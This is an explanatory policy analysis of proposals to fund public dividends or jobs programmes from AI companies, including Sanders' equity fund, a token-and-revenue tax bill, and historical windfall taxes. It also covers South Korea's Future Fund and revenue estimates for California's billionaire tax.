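Sanders' office put the fund's value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That figure implies that the companies in question, or their AI businesses, are worth $14 trillion. Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

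$350 billion ÷ 342 million people ≈ $1,020 each

The payment would come once a year, not once a month as in Reason's headline. If Congress spent the whole amount on these payments, nothing would be left for the health care, education and housing that the bill also lists. Someone who had lost a $60,000 job would get the same $1,020 as everyone else, less than 2% of the lost wage. The bill only authorises the spending, so Congress would have to approve it every year.

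The arithmetic is correct if the $7 trillion figure is accurate, but the fund would hold shares rather than the cash people need. Under the bill, no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. Sanders told reporters the money would come from company dividends, but he acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

Companies pay the same dividend on every share. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, with the other half going to private shareholders, including founders. All the companies in the S&P 500 together pay roughly that much in dividends each year. If the AI companies instead paid dividends worth 0.5% of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person.

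The commission could also raise the cash by using its board seats to demand higher dividends, but a company that was losing money would have to borrow or issue more shares to pay them. Alternatively, the Treasury could borrow the $350 billion against the rising value of the shares. That would add to the national debt and would pay off only if the shares' value grew faster than the interest.

The commission might also sell shares. Roll Call reports that it could not, but the bill prevents a payout from forcing a sale and does not plainly forbid the commission from choosing to sell. Selling shares to fund the dividend would reduce the public's control. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, the state's stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years.

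The levy could also reduce the fund's value, as Reason argues. If investors expected the commission to put other goals ahead of profit and valued the companies a fifth lower, the annual payment would fall to about $820. Sanders' office replies that the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. It is true that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the payments would still shrink. The bill cites Alaska's state fund, which was built from oil revenue and paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The Sanders fund would probably be more volatile, since all its shares would be in one industry.

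### The state as owner and regulator

Donald Kimball argued in the *Washington Examiner* that if the government half owned AI companies, it would have an incentive to make sure they never failed (Kimball, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*). The bill forbids the commission to use the fund for bailouts. But Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and it would face pressure to do so if the company's collapse would cut every American's payment.

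Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that the government could be neutral toward AI companies. "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," he wrote, as quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. He also says the plan differs from Norway's and Alaska's funds, which invest revenue from resources the state already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because it draws on humanity's collective knowledge.

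To limit conflicts of interest, the bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter and bar it from using its stakes to coordinate competing companies. Neither rule addresses DeHaven's main point, that fining an AI company or delaying its product would reduce the value of a fund owned by the same government that regulates it.

### Public stakes without the 50%

A public stake in AI has support well beyond Sanders. President Trump said in June 2026 that "pieces could be given to the American public". Sam Altman of OpenAI met Sanders that month and agreed that the public should have a stake. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. Its proposal is mainly about sharing returns, while Sanders told Roll Call that he also wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and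 say no".

Altman had already proposed a tax payable in shares in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Every year, companies above a certain size would have transferred shares worth 2.5% of their market value to a national fund, and landowners would have paid 2.5% of their land's value in cash. At that rate a company would take about 27 years to hand over half its equity, which would give it time to adjust and investors time to earn a return. The fund would have distributed cash and shares to every adult. Recipients who needed money could sell their shares, so the plan did not depend on companies paying dividends. But the public would have had less control, because the votes would have been spread among some 250 million people.

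### A tax on AI sales that rises with unemployment

Casar, Foushee and Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House in August. Their tax would raise cash from the first year. All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, a tighter earmark than in either of Sanders' bills.

The administration would make grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profit organisations to hire people for public jobs. Employers would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health cover similar to that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could go to training, which Casar has suggested would be inadequate on its own during mass unemployment.

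According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, each company would calculate two amounts every year and pay the larger:

- Token amount = token rate × market value of the tokens its models process
- Revenue amount = revenue rate × (income from AI services + certain transactions with related companies)

The token rate is 2% and the revenue rate is 3% when unemployment is 5% or less, and both rise according to a formula when it is higher. The bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which is slightly higher than the headline rate because it also counts people who have stopped looking for work in the belief that there is none. A graduate who gave up after months of rejections could therefore help push up the tax without ever having lost a job.

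Casar explained the double calculation to the *New York Times*, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. AI companies decide what counts as a token, so they could redefine it to pay less, and the revenue measure guards against that. Take a company with $10 billion of AI revenue and suppose that it has either few free users or many:

| | Few free users | Many free users |
|---|---|---|
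| Market value of tokens processed | $9 billion | $18 billion |
| Token amount (2%) | $180 million | $360 million |
| AI revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue amount (3%) | $300 million | $300 million |
| Tax due | $300 million | $360 million |

The token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which would mainly happen at a company that gave away a lot of AI use or bundled it with other products. This depends on whether free use counts. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, describes a tax on tokens that companies "sell", whereas PRIA describes a tax on tokens "processed". If only sold tokens counted, the revenue amount would almost always be larger.

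A founder who owned a fifth of this company would bear at most $60 million of a $300 million bill, far less than an equity levy or a wealth tax would take. The company would owe the tax even in years when it lost money. Casar counts this as an advantage, because employers may dismiss workers long before AI companies become profitable. But a revenue tax takes the largest share of profit from the companies with the thinnest margins. A 3% rate takes 30% of a company's profit if its margin is 10%, but only 10% if its margin is 30%.

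### How much the House bill would raise

The sponsors' announcement gives no revenue estimate, but the size of the AI market allows a rough one. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was taking in $2 billion a month, and Anthropic said in April that its sales were running at more than $30 billion a year. A 3% tax on their combined sales of about $54 billion a year would raise $1.6 billion. Sales have grown since, and other companies would pay too, so $100 billion is a reasonable starting point for the tax base. The table also shows the revenue from larger markets and from a 10% rate, which is an illustration and not in the bill. The job figures are based on a cost of $60,000 a year per public job, including benefits and administration, and on all the money going to jobs.

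| Taxable AI revenue | Raised at 3% | Jobs at 3% | Raised at 10% | Jobs at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $3 billion | 50,000 | $10 billion | 167,000 |
| $500 billion | $15 billion | 250,000 | $50 billion | 833,000 |
| $1 trillion | $30 billion | 500,000 | $100 billion | 1.7 million |

One percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. At today's scale the tax could fund jobs for roughly 3% of them, and it would need a base ten times larger and a rate three times higher to fund jobs for them all. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, accepts that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace many jobs, but says it would raise much more if AI did. It seems right that revenue would rise with job losses, but a company can replace a $60,000 employee with AI that costs a few thousand dollars a year, so job losses could grow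 much faster than AI revenue.

In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), which predates the bill, Casar suggested adjusting the rate until the programme created jobs as fast as AI eliminated them. He cited the fee that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for poorer households, which the government resets every quarter. The rate needed to meet that goal might be very different from 3%.

### Would the tax discourage automation?

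Casar also wants the tax to help offset the payroll tax that employers save when they automate a job. The employer's share is 7.65% of wages, or $4,590 a year for a $60,000 worker. If AI could do the job for $10,000 a year, a 3% tax would add at most $300 to the cost. The employer would save about $54,000 a year by automating, including the payroll tax, so $300 is unlikely to change the decision. The AI tax rate would have to be about 46% to match the payroll tax in this example.

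The low starting rate also weakens the objection that the tax would hold back American AI. Casar concedes that the tax might slow adoption, but he calls this "a feature as much as a bug" because workers would have more time to adapt. On competition with China, he says he has no interest in a race to the bottom. These arguments would be tested only if unemployment drove the rate up sharply.

### Recessions, free models and higher prices

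Because the rate is tied to unemployment, it would rise in any recession, whatever the cause. After the 2008 financial crisis, American unemployment stayed above 5% for more than seven years for reasons unrelated to language models. Under the bill, AI companies would have paid the higher rates throughout. Supporters could answer that people need public jobs in every recession, but that is an argument for funding the jobs from general taxation, not for charging AI companies for layoffs they didn't cause.

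The rate and the base could also move in opposite directions. If an AI crash caused a recession, and AI revenue fell from $100 billion to $50 billion while the tax rate on revenue doubled from 3% to 6%, the tax would still raise $3 billion, but many more people would be out of work. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might include a pandemic but probably not an ordinary downturn.

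Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because there may be no seller to tax. Under the bill, a company that uses such a model would pay, but only if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs. Tax officials would have to find these companies, estimate a market value for tokens that nobody sold, and decide whether each company was saving on staff or doing extra work. A company that stopped hiring junior employees would be hard to classify. A tax on a few large sellers is easy to collect, but each increase in the rate would give customers another reason to switch to models they run themselves.

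Casar intends AI providers, not consumers, to pay the tax. The law can decide who sends the money to the Treasury, but not who bears the cost. Every large provider would face the same tax, so each could raise its prices with little fear of losing customers to the others. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI*, Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation expects providers to pass the tax on and calls it regressive, meaning it takes a larger share of income from poorer people. In the same article, the economist Lee Lockwood is more open to a token tax and says taxing consumption could raise a lot if wages collapsed while spending stayed high.

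How regressive the tax would be depends on who buys AI. Businesses buy much of it, and some of the cost would fall on their owners. Free-to-use models would also limit how far providers could raise prices. If providers passed on two-thirds of the $300 million bill in the earlier example to customers, the founder with a fifth of the company would bear $20 million of the rest.

### Other taxes on AI companies

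Several politicians have proposed variations on these designs. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has planned an AI tax that would pay for displaced workers' retraining, and for income support and health cover while they train, according to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*. A separate measure would trigger a government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. The two-quarter wait would filter out brief spikes but delay help for those who lost their jobs first.

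Dario Amodei suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use, which is close to the House bill's starting rate. The levy would raise $3 billion on $100 billion of revenue, or about $9 per American if shared equally. Amodei has since written that income support for a large part of the workforce may become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggested paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, proposed an "AI dividend" for the public. Tom Steyer, a billionaire investor, made a token tax part of his campaign for governor of California.

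Other plans would tax data centres. Senator Ron Wyden would tax data-centre operators' gross receipts and end a rule that lets them deduct the full cost of equipment at once, as Leddy reported in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres one cent for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. She expects to raise $1.76 billion a year for uses such as housing and public lands. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together would have paid under the House bill in the spring of 2026.

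Data centres are easier to measure than tokens because their operators can't redefine a kilowatt-hour. But operators can build new data centres abroad and serve American customers from there. Economists at the Tax Foundation objected to Wyden's plan to end the equipment deduction for this reason, and Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warned that blocking data centres would also push them abroad. Lincicome would still end the industry's subsidies, because he thinks American demand is strong enough for companies to build data centres without them.

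## Have windfall taxes paid for help to workers before?

The closest precedent for the current proposals is a windfall tax that the British government introduced in 1997 to pay for a programme to get unemployed people into work. The tax raised the expected amount, but by 2001 the government had spent more of the money on school buildings than on helping unemployed people. A windfall tax applies only to profit above a normal level, whereas the House bill would tax AI companies' sales whether or not they made any profit.

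### How a windfall tax works

The basic formula is short:

Windfall tax = tax rate × (actual profit − normal profit)

The difficulty lies in deciding what counts as normal. During the world wars, governments in France, Britain and the United States either set a normal rate of return on a company's capital or took its average profit from several pre-war years, according to the Centre for Progressive Policy's *Funding fair growth*. The two methods can give different bills. Suppose a chip company has $20 billion of capital, earned an average of $1 billion a year before a boom, and now earns $6 billion:

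| | Normal return of 10% on capital | Average of past profits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal profit | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Excess profit | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Tax at 25% | $1 billion | $1.25 billion |

A founder who owned 4% of this company would bear $40 million of the smaller bill. The second method would suit AI developers badly, because a company that has lost money for years has no past profit. All the profit from its first profitable year would look like a windfall, even if it covered only a small part of the earlier losses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would owe nothing under either method while they remain unprofitable, and chipmakers would pay most of the tax.

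A windfall tax is usually a one-off tax on past profits, as Stuart Adam of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research group, explains in *Is it time for a windfall tax?* (2022). Because a company cannot change its past profits, its bill stays the same whether it expands, shrinks or moves abroad, so the tax gives it no reason to do any of those things.

A windfall tax can discourage investment if companies expect it to recur. Suppose a factory costs $10 billion and has an even chance of returning $15 billion or $6 billion. The average return is $10.5 billion, so it is worth building. If investors expect a 30% tax on any return above $11 billion, the good outcome falls to $13.8 billion, but the bad one stays at $6 billion because the tax doesn't refund losses. The average return drops to $9.9 billion, which is less than the factory costs, so they don't invest.

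The advantage of a one-off tax therefore depends on whether companies believe it will happen only once. Chennells's *The windfall tax* makes the same point about the British tax of 1997. The Economics Observatory's *Levies on energy profits* reports that most researchers oppose even one-off windfall taxes, because such taxes make the tax system less predictable and may push companies towards countries with steadier rules. Some critics also think it is unfair to tax profits that a company earned within the rules of the time.

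### Britain's tax on privatised utilities

British governments sold the state's telephone, gas, water and electricity companies in the 1980s and 1990s. Many people thought the state had sold them too cheaply, and resented the job cuts, large pay rises for executives and generous dividends that followed. The Labour Party promised to tax the companies if it won the 1997 election, and Gordon Brown, the new chancellor, did so in his first budget that July.

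The *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997* measured the windfall by asking what each company should have sold for:

Windfall = 9 × average annual profit in the first four years − price at privatisation

Parliament set the tax at 23% of the windfall. Suppose the state sold a company for £1 billion and the company then made £200 million a year after tax. The formula would value it at £1.8 billion, so the windfall would be £800 million and the tax £184 million.

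The basic formula can also be written as a tax on profit above a normal level. Dividing the price by nine gives a normal profit of £111 million a year, a return of about 11%. The company earned £89 million a year more than that, or £356 million over the four years, and the tax took about 52% of the excess. A company that had been private for only a year or so had one year's profit on record but faced the same multiplier, so it owed about twice its recorded excess.

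More than 30 companies paid a total of about £5.2 billion in two instalments. They included British Telecom, British Gas, the airport operator BAA and Railtrack, which owned the railway tracks. Brown expected £2.1 billion of it to come from the electricity industry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *UK utilities hit by 'windfall' taxation plan*.

The tax missed many of the people who had gained. Bond, Klemm and Simpson (2001), in *Labour and business taxes*, point out that investors who bought cheap shares and sold them soon afterwards kept their profits. The cost fell on whoever held the shares when news of the tax reached the market. A windfall tax on an AI company would likewise miss early investors who had already sold their shares. This would matter less for founders, who tend to keep large stakes for years.

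Later studies were mostly critical. Economics Observatory cites one that found no abnormal returns to tax and another that linked the tax to job losses. If the second is right, jobs lost at the utilities offset some of the gains from the employment programme.

### Where the £5.2 billion went

Brown's first plan gave £3.15 billion to the New Deal for Young People, the largest of several programmes for people out of work. By December 1998 the figure was £2.6 billion, a minister told Parliament, as Hansard (1998), its official record, shows. Actual spending was far lower. The UK government's 2001 budget lists what it had spent by March of that year:

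| Use of the windfall tax, 1997 to 2001 | Amount |
|---|---|
| School buildings | £1.42 billion |
| Unemployed people aged 18 to 24 | £970 million |
| Unemployed people aged 25 and over | £220 million |
| Lone parents | £110 million |
| Disabled people | £40 million |
| Other programmes | About £100 million |
| Total (rounded separately) | £2.89 billion |

Part of the underspending was good news, because youth unemployment was falling and more participants than expected left the programme in its cheap first stage. David Blunkett, the minister responsible, told Parliament that only about 40% of entrants went on to the costlier later stages in 1999–2000 (Hansard, 2000).

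Workers who had just lost their jobs got very little from the package. The closest thing to help for displaced workers was a planned service for places hit by mass redundancies. The government gave it £5 million a year, about 0.5% of the welfare-to-work money for 2001–02.

Earmarking the windfall tax for the New Deal also mattered less than it appeared to. Bond and colleagues argue that nothing of substance would have changed if the government had assigned the tax to military spending and paid for the New Deal from other taxes. Because money is interchangeable, earmarking a tax for a programme makes a difference to its funding only if the government would not otherwise have paid for it. Earmarking may still have helped politically, since voters could see who would pay for the New Deal.

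The British government made the New Deal permanent in 1999, but the windfall tax that funded it was temporary. Windfall money was due to cover all of the new employment fund's £1.05 billion of spending in 2001–02, about half the next year and none in 2003–04, when general taxation would take over. An American windfall tax that paid for permanent retraining would also run out.

### What the New Deal did for jobs

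The New Deal for Young People was compulsory for people aged 18 to 24 who had claimed unemployment benefit for six months. They began with up to four months of advice and help with job applications. Those still out of work then took one of four options:

- a job with a private employer, who received a subsidy for up to six months
- full-time education or training for up to a year
- a placement with a voluntary organisation
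- work on an environmental project

Eligibility depended on being unemployed, so the programme could help young people who had never had a job. That makes it a better fit than wage insurance for young Americans who are struggling to get hired, although six months is a long wait.

By October 2001, 339,000 participants had worked at least once, and 244,000 had left for unsubsidised jobs that lasted more than 13 weeks. But many would have found work anyway in a growing economy. A committee of MPs put the share at 60%, according to Public Finance's *New Deal jobs precarious* (2000).

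The National Audit Office (2002), in *The New Deal for Young People*, therefore looked at how many more people were in work at any one time because of the programme. It put the gain among young people at between 8,000 and 20,000. Research for the government had estimated 15,000, plus about 10,000 more jobs for older people because extra competition for work holds down wages and encourages hiring. The auditors thought these estimates reasonable but not robust, because the programme went nationwide three months after it began in 12 trial areas, leaving researchers no area without it for long-term comparison.

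The government had spent £668 million on the programme by March 2000. After subtracting savings on benefits and extra tax receipts, the auditors put the net cost at about £140 million a year, or £5,000 to £8,000 a year for each additional person in work. Ministers later replied that this overstated the long-run cost because some gains would come later (Hansard, 2003). The auditors also estimated that the programme raised national income by at least £200 million a year, while the Treasury claimed £500 million.

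Even the lower estimate suggests that the New Deal was worth its net cost. The programme was still small next to the tax that paid for it, and it ran in a strong labour market with plenty of vacancies. If AI reduced entry-level jobs, advice and short-term subsidies would probably achieve less.

### The American oil tax of 1980

The United States had a much larger windfall tax in the 1980s. Oil prices had soared, and the federal government was lifting price controls that had kept American producers from benefiting. In April 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, which was meant to capture part of their gain. The tax depended mainly on the price of oil, not on profit. It took up to 70% of the difference between the price of a barrel and a base price that rose with inflation. At that rate, a producer owed $10.50 on a barrel that sold for $30 and had a base price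 of $15. The taxable amount could not exceed 90% of the net income from the barrel, so producers owed nothing on a well that was losing money.

Congress expected the tax to raise about $393 billion by 1990. It raised about $80 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The net gain was only about $40 billion, because producers could deduct the tax from their taxable income. Forecasters had assumed that oil prices would keep rising, but they fell through the early 1980s and collapsed in 1986. Congress repealed the tax in 1988.

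The research service also estimated that the tax cut American oil output by between 1% and 8%, because it applied to domestic oil but not imports. Congress intended the net revenue for income tax cuts, help for poorer households, and energy and transport projects, and set aside none for displaced workers. The AI boom could fade as the oil boom did, and a ten-year retraining promise based on peak profits could then run short of money.

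### Europe's energy levies

Energy prices jumped again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That October, European Union governments agreed to tax the excess profits of oil, gas, coal and refining companies at a rate of at least 33%. They defined excess profit as anything more than 20% above a company's average profit for 2018 to 2021. A company that averaged €1 billion and made €3 billion in 2022 had €1.8 billion of excess profit and owed at least €594 million. Governments had to use the money mainly to help households and businesses with energy costs. They were allowed but not required to contribute to joint European measures that protected jobs or retrained workers, so the levies are weak evidence that windfall taxes pay for help to workers.

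Britain had already passed the *Energy (Oil and Gas) Profits Levy Act 2022* in July. It added a 25% charge to the tax on profits from British oil and gas fields, and the government said the levy would end by December 2025. Later governments raised the rate to 38% and moved the end date to March 2030. The *Oil and Gas Revenue Levy draft legislation* would create another levy, on exceptional revenues. In 2001 Bond and colleagues had praised the Labour government for keeping its word and leaving North Sea producers alone. But because the 2022 levy was extended, AI companies would have reason to doubt a promise that a tax on them would be temporary.

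### South Korea's citizen dividend

The AI boom has reached government budgets fastest in South Korea, where Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make memory chips for AI data centres. On 11 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, proposed a "national dividend" on Facebook. He argued that the chip companies' success depended on an industrial base the whole nation had built over half a century. His model was Norway, which put its oil revenue into a state fund in the 1990s and spends the returns, according to The Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026). He listed possible uses including pensions, rural basic income, start-ups run by young people and training for the move to an AI economy, AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* reports.

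Investors took the post as a possible new levy on the chipmakers. The Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell by as much as 5.1% the next day. It recovered some of the loss after Kim said he meant "excess tax revenue" from existing taxes, as Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' From AI* (2026) reported. The president's office said the views were his own. The partial recovery suggests that fear of a new tax was an important cause of the fall, though one day's trading is not enough to measure its effect.

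The government then adopted much of the idea without the dividend. In July President Lee Jae Myung announced a fund for the extra revenue, and in August the budget ministry explained what would go into it. "Windfall revenue" is tax revenue above its long-term trend because of a major economic change, while surplus revenue is the amount above the official forecast, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026). A boom that officials forecast can therefore produce windfall revenue without a surplus. South Korea doesn't have to define a normal profit for Samsung under this approach, but it still has to decide how much tax revenue is normal.

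The National Assembly approved the Future Fund on 2 December. The opposition People Power Party had wanted to repay government debt instead, and it won two concessions, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The government can change the fund's spending by no more than 20% without parliament's consent, though the government had wanted 30%, and it may use spare money to redeem government bonds.

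The fund will start with 201.5 trillion won, or about $152 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). That is about $2,900 for every resident, and it required no new tax on companies. Lawmakers have already added 4.1 trillion won to the 2027 budget, and the government will cover the increase from the fund's reserves, Im (2026) reported in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만*. According to the same article, public debt could grow if the extra revenue stops in 2029.

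The fund has broad purposes, including AI and energy projects, regional development, education, and help for young people with jobs, housing, marriage and childbirth. The ministry's August list did not mention the training that Kim Yong-beom had proposed, and it included nothing specifically for displaced workers. The fund plans to spend nearly 39 trillion won in 2027, almost a fifth of its starting capital, whereas Norway aims to spend about 3% of its fund a year so that the money lasts.

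The idea of a dividend resurfaced around the time of the vote. Kim Min-seok, who leads the ruling Democratic Party, called for a "K-Bonus" because real household incomes had fallen 2.1% in a year while chip exports boomed. Some analysts suggest payments of about 150,000 won ($114) each, from the 20% of next year's fund spending that the government can adjust. But Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute says the rule allowing adjustments covers only existing programmes, so parliament would have to pass an extra budget (Kim Bo-kyoung, 2026, *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*). The opposition calls the plan a bid for votes and says it would feed inflation while the central bank is raising interest rates.

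### A voluntary alternative

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits. The clause would define such profits relative to world output, and the share given away would rise with them. Profits of 1% of world output would exceed $1 trillion a year. Because such profits seemed unlikely, the promise would cost a company little when it signed and might earn it public goodwill. The donations were meant to benefit humanity broadly, so displaced workers would have had no special claim on them.

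No leading AI developer has publicly adopted the clause. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, introduced in 2019 and dropped when the company restructured in 2025. Several industry leaders, including Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, have instead suggested a universal income funded by taxes on AI companies, according to Semafor. A tax would also bind their competitors, whereas a company that signed the clause alone would have to explain to its investors why its rivals had not.

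## Would founders move away?

A founder who expects a wealth tax may be able to escape it by moving before it applies. The risk is greatest when only one state charges the tax, since a Californian can move to Texas or Florida without giving up citizenship. The best-documented case is California's Proposition 40, a one-time tax on billionaires that voters rejected in November 2026. Because the tax never took effect, its yield can only be estimated, and forecasts range from a gain of more than $100 billion to a net loss of about $39 billion.

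### What Proposition 40 would have charged

The measure would have taxed billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026 at 5% of their net wealth on 31 December 2026. The rate applied to the whole fortune but rose gradually from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion, which made the cliff less steep than the one in the Sanders bill. The tax excluded pensions and directly owned real estate.

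Billionaires could have paid the tax in full in 2027 or spread it over five years. Spreading it would have added about 15% to the bill, according to *Prop 40*, a guide from the Hoover Institution, a right-leaning research centre at Stanford University. The founder with $9.9 billion after debts would have owed $495 million in one payment, or about $569 million in instalments.

The state would have had to spend 90% of the money on health care and the rest on education, food assistance and running the tax (Legislative Analyst's Office, *Proposition 40*, 2026). Supporters wanted to replace federal money that Congress had cut, mainly from Medi-Cal, California's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. None of the revenue was reserved for displaced workers. Those who lost their employer's health cover along with their jobs might have qualified for Medi-Cal, but on the same basis as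 anyone else with a low income.

### From $109.5 billion to $40 billion

Four of the experts who helped draft California's 2026 billionaire tax, including Emmanuel Saez, estimated that it would raise about $100 billion. In *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax*, Galle, Gamage and colleagues (2026) assumed only 10% avoidance, reasoning that most of the wealth was in listed shares and that the state could thoroughly audit about 200 people.

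Joshua Rauh, Benjamin Jaros and three co-authors at the Hoover Institution began with the same fortunes and arrived at about $40 billion. They summarised their steps in Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*:

| Step | Tax raised |
|---|---|
| 5% of $2.19 trillion | $109.5 billion |
| Supporters' estimate: subtract 10% for avoidance | $98.6 billion, rounded to $100 billion |
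| Hoover estimate: instead remove earlier leavers and directly held homes | $94.2 billion |
| Remove six billionaires who announced that they had left | $67.5 billion |
| Remove others who may have left quietly | About $40 billion |

The correction to $94.2 billion is mostly sound. *Forbes* still listed Larry Ellison of Oracle as a Californian, although he had moved to Hawaii in 2020, and his fortune added about $12 billion to the supporters' figure. Saez later dropped Ellison too. But share prices rose, and new billionaires joined the list. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, counted $2.3 trillion in wealth without Ellison on 1 July 2026 and put the yield at $104 billion. They think the true figure could be higher, because *Forbes* probably misses hundreds of people worth between $1 billion and $4.5 billion.

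The Hoover team's remaining cuts to the revenue estimate depend on which billionaires had left by 1 January. They don't account for billionaires who stayed and understated their wealth, so even $40 billion could be too high.

### Who had left by 1 January?

*Even if every California billionaire left tomorrow, it would take 25 years* (Bove, 2026) names six people who announced departures before the deadline: the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the investor Peter Thiel, the lender Don Hankey, the Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick and the film director Steven Spielberg. Thiel went to Florida, Hankey to Nevada, Kalanick to Texas and Spielberg to New York. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks announced moves after the deadline, too late to avoid the tax if the courts upheld it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would stay.

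Most of the disputed revenue would have come from Larry Page and Sergey Brin. At the end of 2025, Page's shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, were worth $244 billion and Brin's $225 billion, so the tax on their shares would have been about $23 billion. The Hoover team subtracts about $27 billion for all six departures.

California determines residency by where a person's home, work and other ties are, so announcing a move is not enough. Unions filed the measure on 15 October 2025, only 77 days before the deadline. Boll and colleagues say Brin divides his time between Nevada and California and still works at Alphabet's offices in Silicon Valley, so he probably remained a resident. Page has a better case for having left, as he has spent little time in the state since late December. Boll and colleagues calculate that the tax would have raised $89 billion instead of $104 billion if Page,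 Thiel, Hankey and Kalanick had all left in time.

Jeff Hoopes, a tax scholar at the University of North Carolina and self-described sceptic of wealth taxes, also thinks the legal test of residency is crucial. "These people have houses everywhere," he told Paviour (2026) in *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off*. But he agrees with the Hoover team that the tax would encourage billionaires to leave.

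### How much income tax would leave with them?

Boll and colleagues estimate that California billionaires paid $4.1 billion in state income tax in 2025 and about $3 billion a year on average since 2019. The 2025 figure is about 0.2% of their wealth. At that rate, even if every billionaire left, the lost income tax would take about 25 years to match the revenue from a 5% wealth tax. This comparison assumes that they all owe the wealth tax before they leave and that a dollar in 25 years is worth the same as a dollar now.

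The richest founders pay much less than 0.2%. Boll and colleagues used company filings to estimate the state income tax that four of them paid on their company shares, pay and dividends:

| Founder | Average income tax a year, 2019 to 2025 | 5% of company shares, end of 2025 | Years of income tax this equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | $76 million | $12.2 billion | 161 |
| Sergey Brin | $52 million | $11.3 billion | 217 |
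| Mark Zuckerberg | $95 million | $11.3 billion | 119 |
| Jensen Huang | $45 million | $8.0 billion | 178 |

Page and Brin paid no state income tax on their Alphabet wealth in 2019, 2020 or 2023, apart from a few cents on a $1 salary, because they sold no shares and Alphabet paid no dividends.

The Hoover team assumes that billionaires collectively pay between $3.3 billion and $5.8 billion a year. Its main scenario assumes the wealthiest people have about 78% of the income of the highest earners. Boll and colleagues use 50%, which is better supported because it comes from research that matched the *Forbes* list to actual tax returns. Jared Walczak separately estimates an annual loss of more than $3.5 billion, as reported in CalTax's *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion*, although his figure includes some sales tax and other effects. That is more than Boll and colleagues think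 all the state's billionaires pay in income tax in a typical year.

Founders' past tax payments may understate what California would lose if they left. A founder who has held shares for 20 years could sell $10 billion of them next year, and would owe the state $1.33 billion if still a resident. Someone who expects to make a large sale therefore has a reason to leave whether or not the state taxes wealth.

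### One calculation with two sets of inputs

The Hoover team's headline figure is a net present value of −$24.7 billion. It compares the one-time tax with the income tax that departing billionaires would never pay:

Net present value = wealth tax raised − (income tax lost each year ÷ net discount rate)

The net discount rate is the rate at which future money loses value, minus the rate at which the lost tax payments would have grown.

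The team did not simply subtract a loss from its $40 billion estimate. Rauh, Jaros and colleagues (2026), in *Net Present Value of the Billionaire Tax Act*, ran 100,000 simulations. The wealth tax raised between $35 billion and $67.5 billion, billionaires' income tax was between $3.3 billion and $5.8 billion a year, and the net discount rate was between 1.5% and 4.5%. On average, the wealth tax raised $51.25 billion, which is 46% less than $94.2 billion. If the state also loses 46% of billionaires' income tax, the averages reproduce the published result. The table compares them with the scenario in which Boll and colleagues assume that four billionaires left in time and that Brin, Zuckerberg and Andy Fang, a co-founder of the delivery company DoorDash, leave later:

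| | Rauh and colleagues | Boll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax raised | $51.25 billion | $89 billion |
| Income tax lost each year | $2.07 billion | $0.51 billion |
| Net discount rate | 2.73% | 2.73% |
| Lost income tax in today's money | $76 billion | $19 billion |
| Net present value | −$24.7 billion | +$70 billion |

The 2.73% is the single rate that gives the same average loss as the Hoover team's range. Boll and colleagues use no discount rate because they expect the losses to be temporary, so the second column treats their annual loss as permanent. Their result would stay positive at any net rate above about 0.6%.

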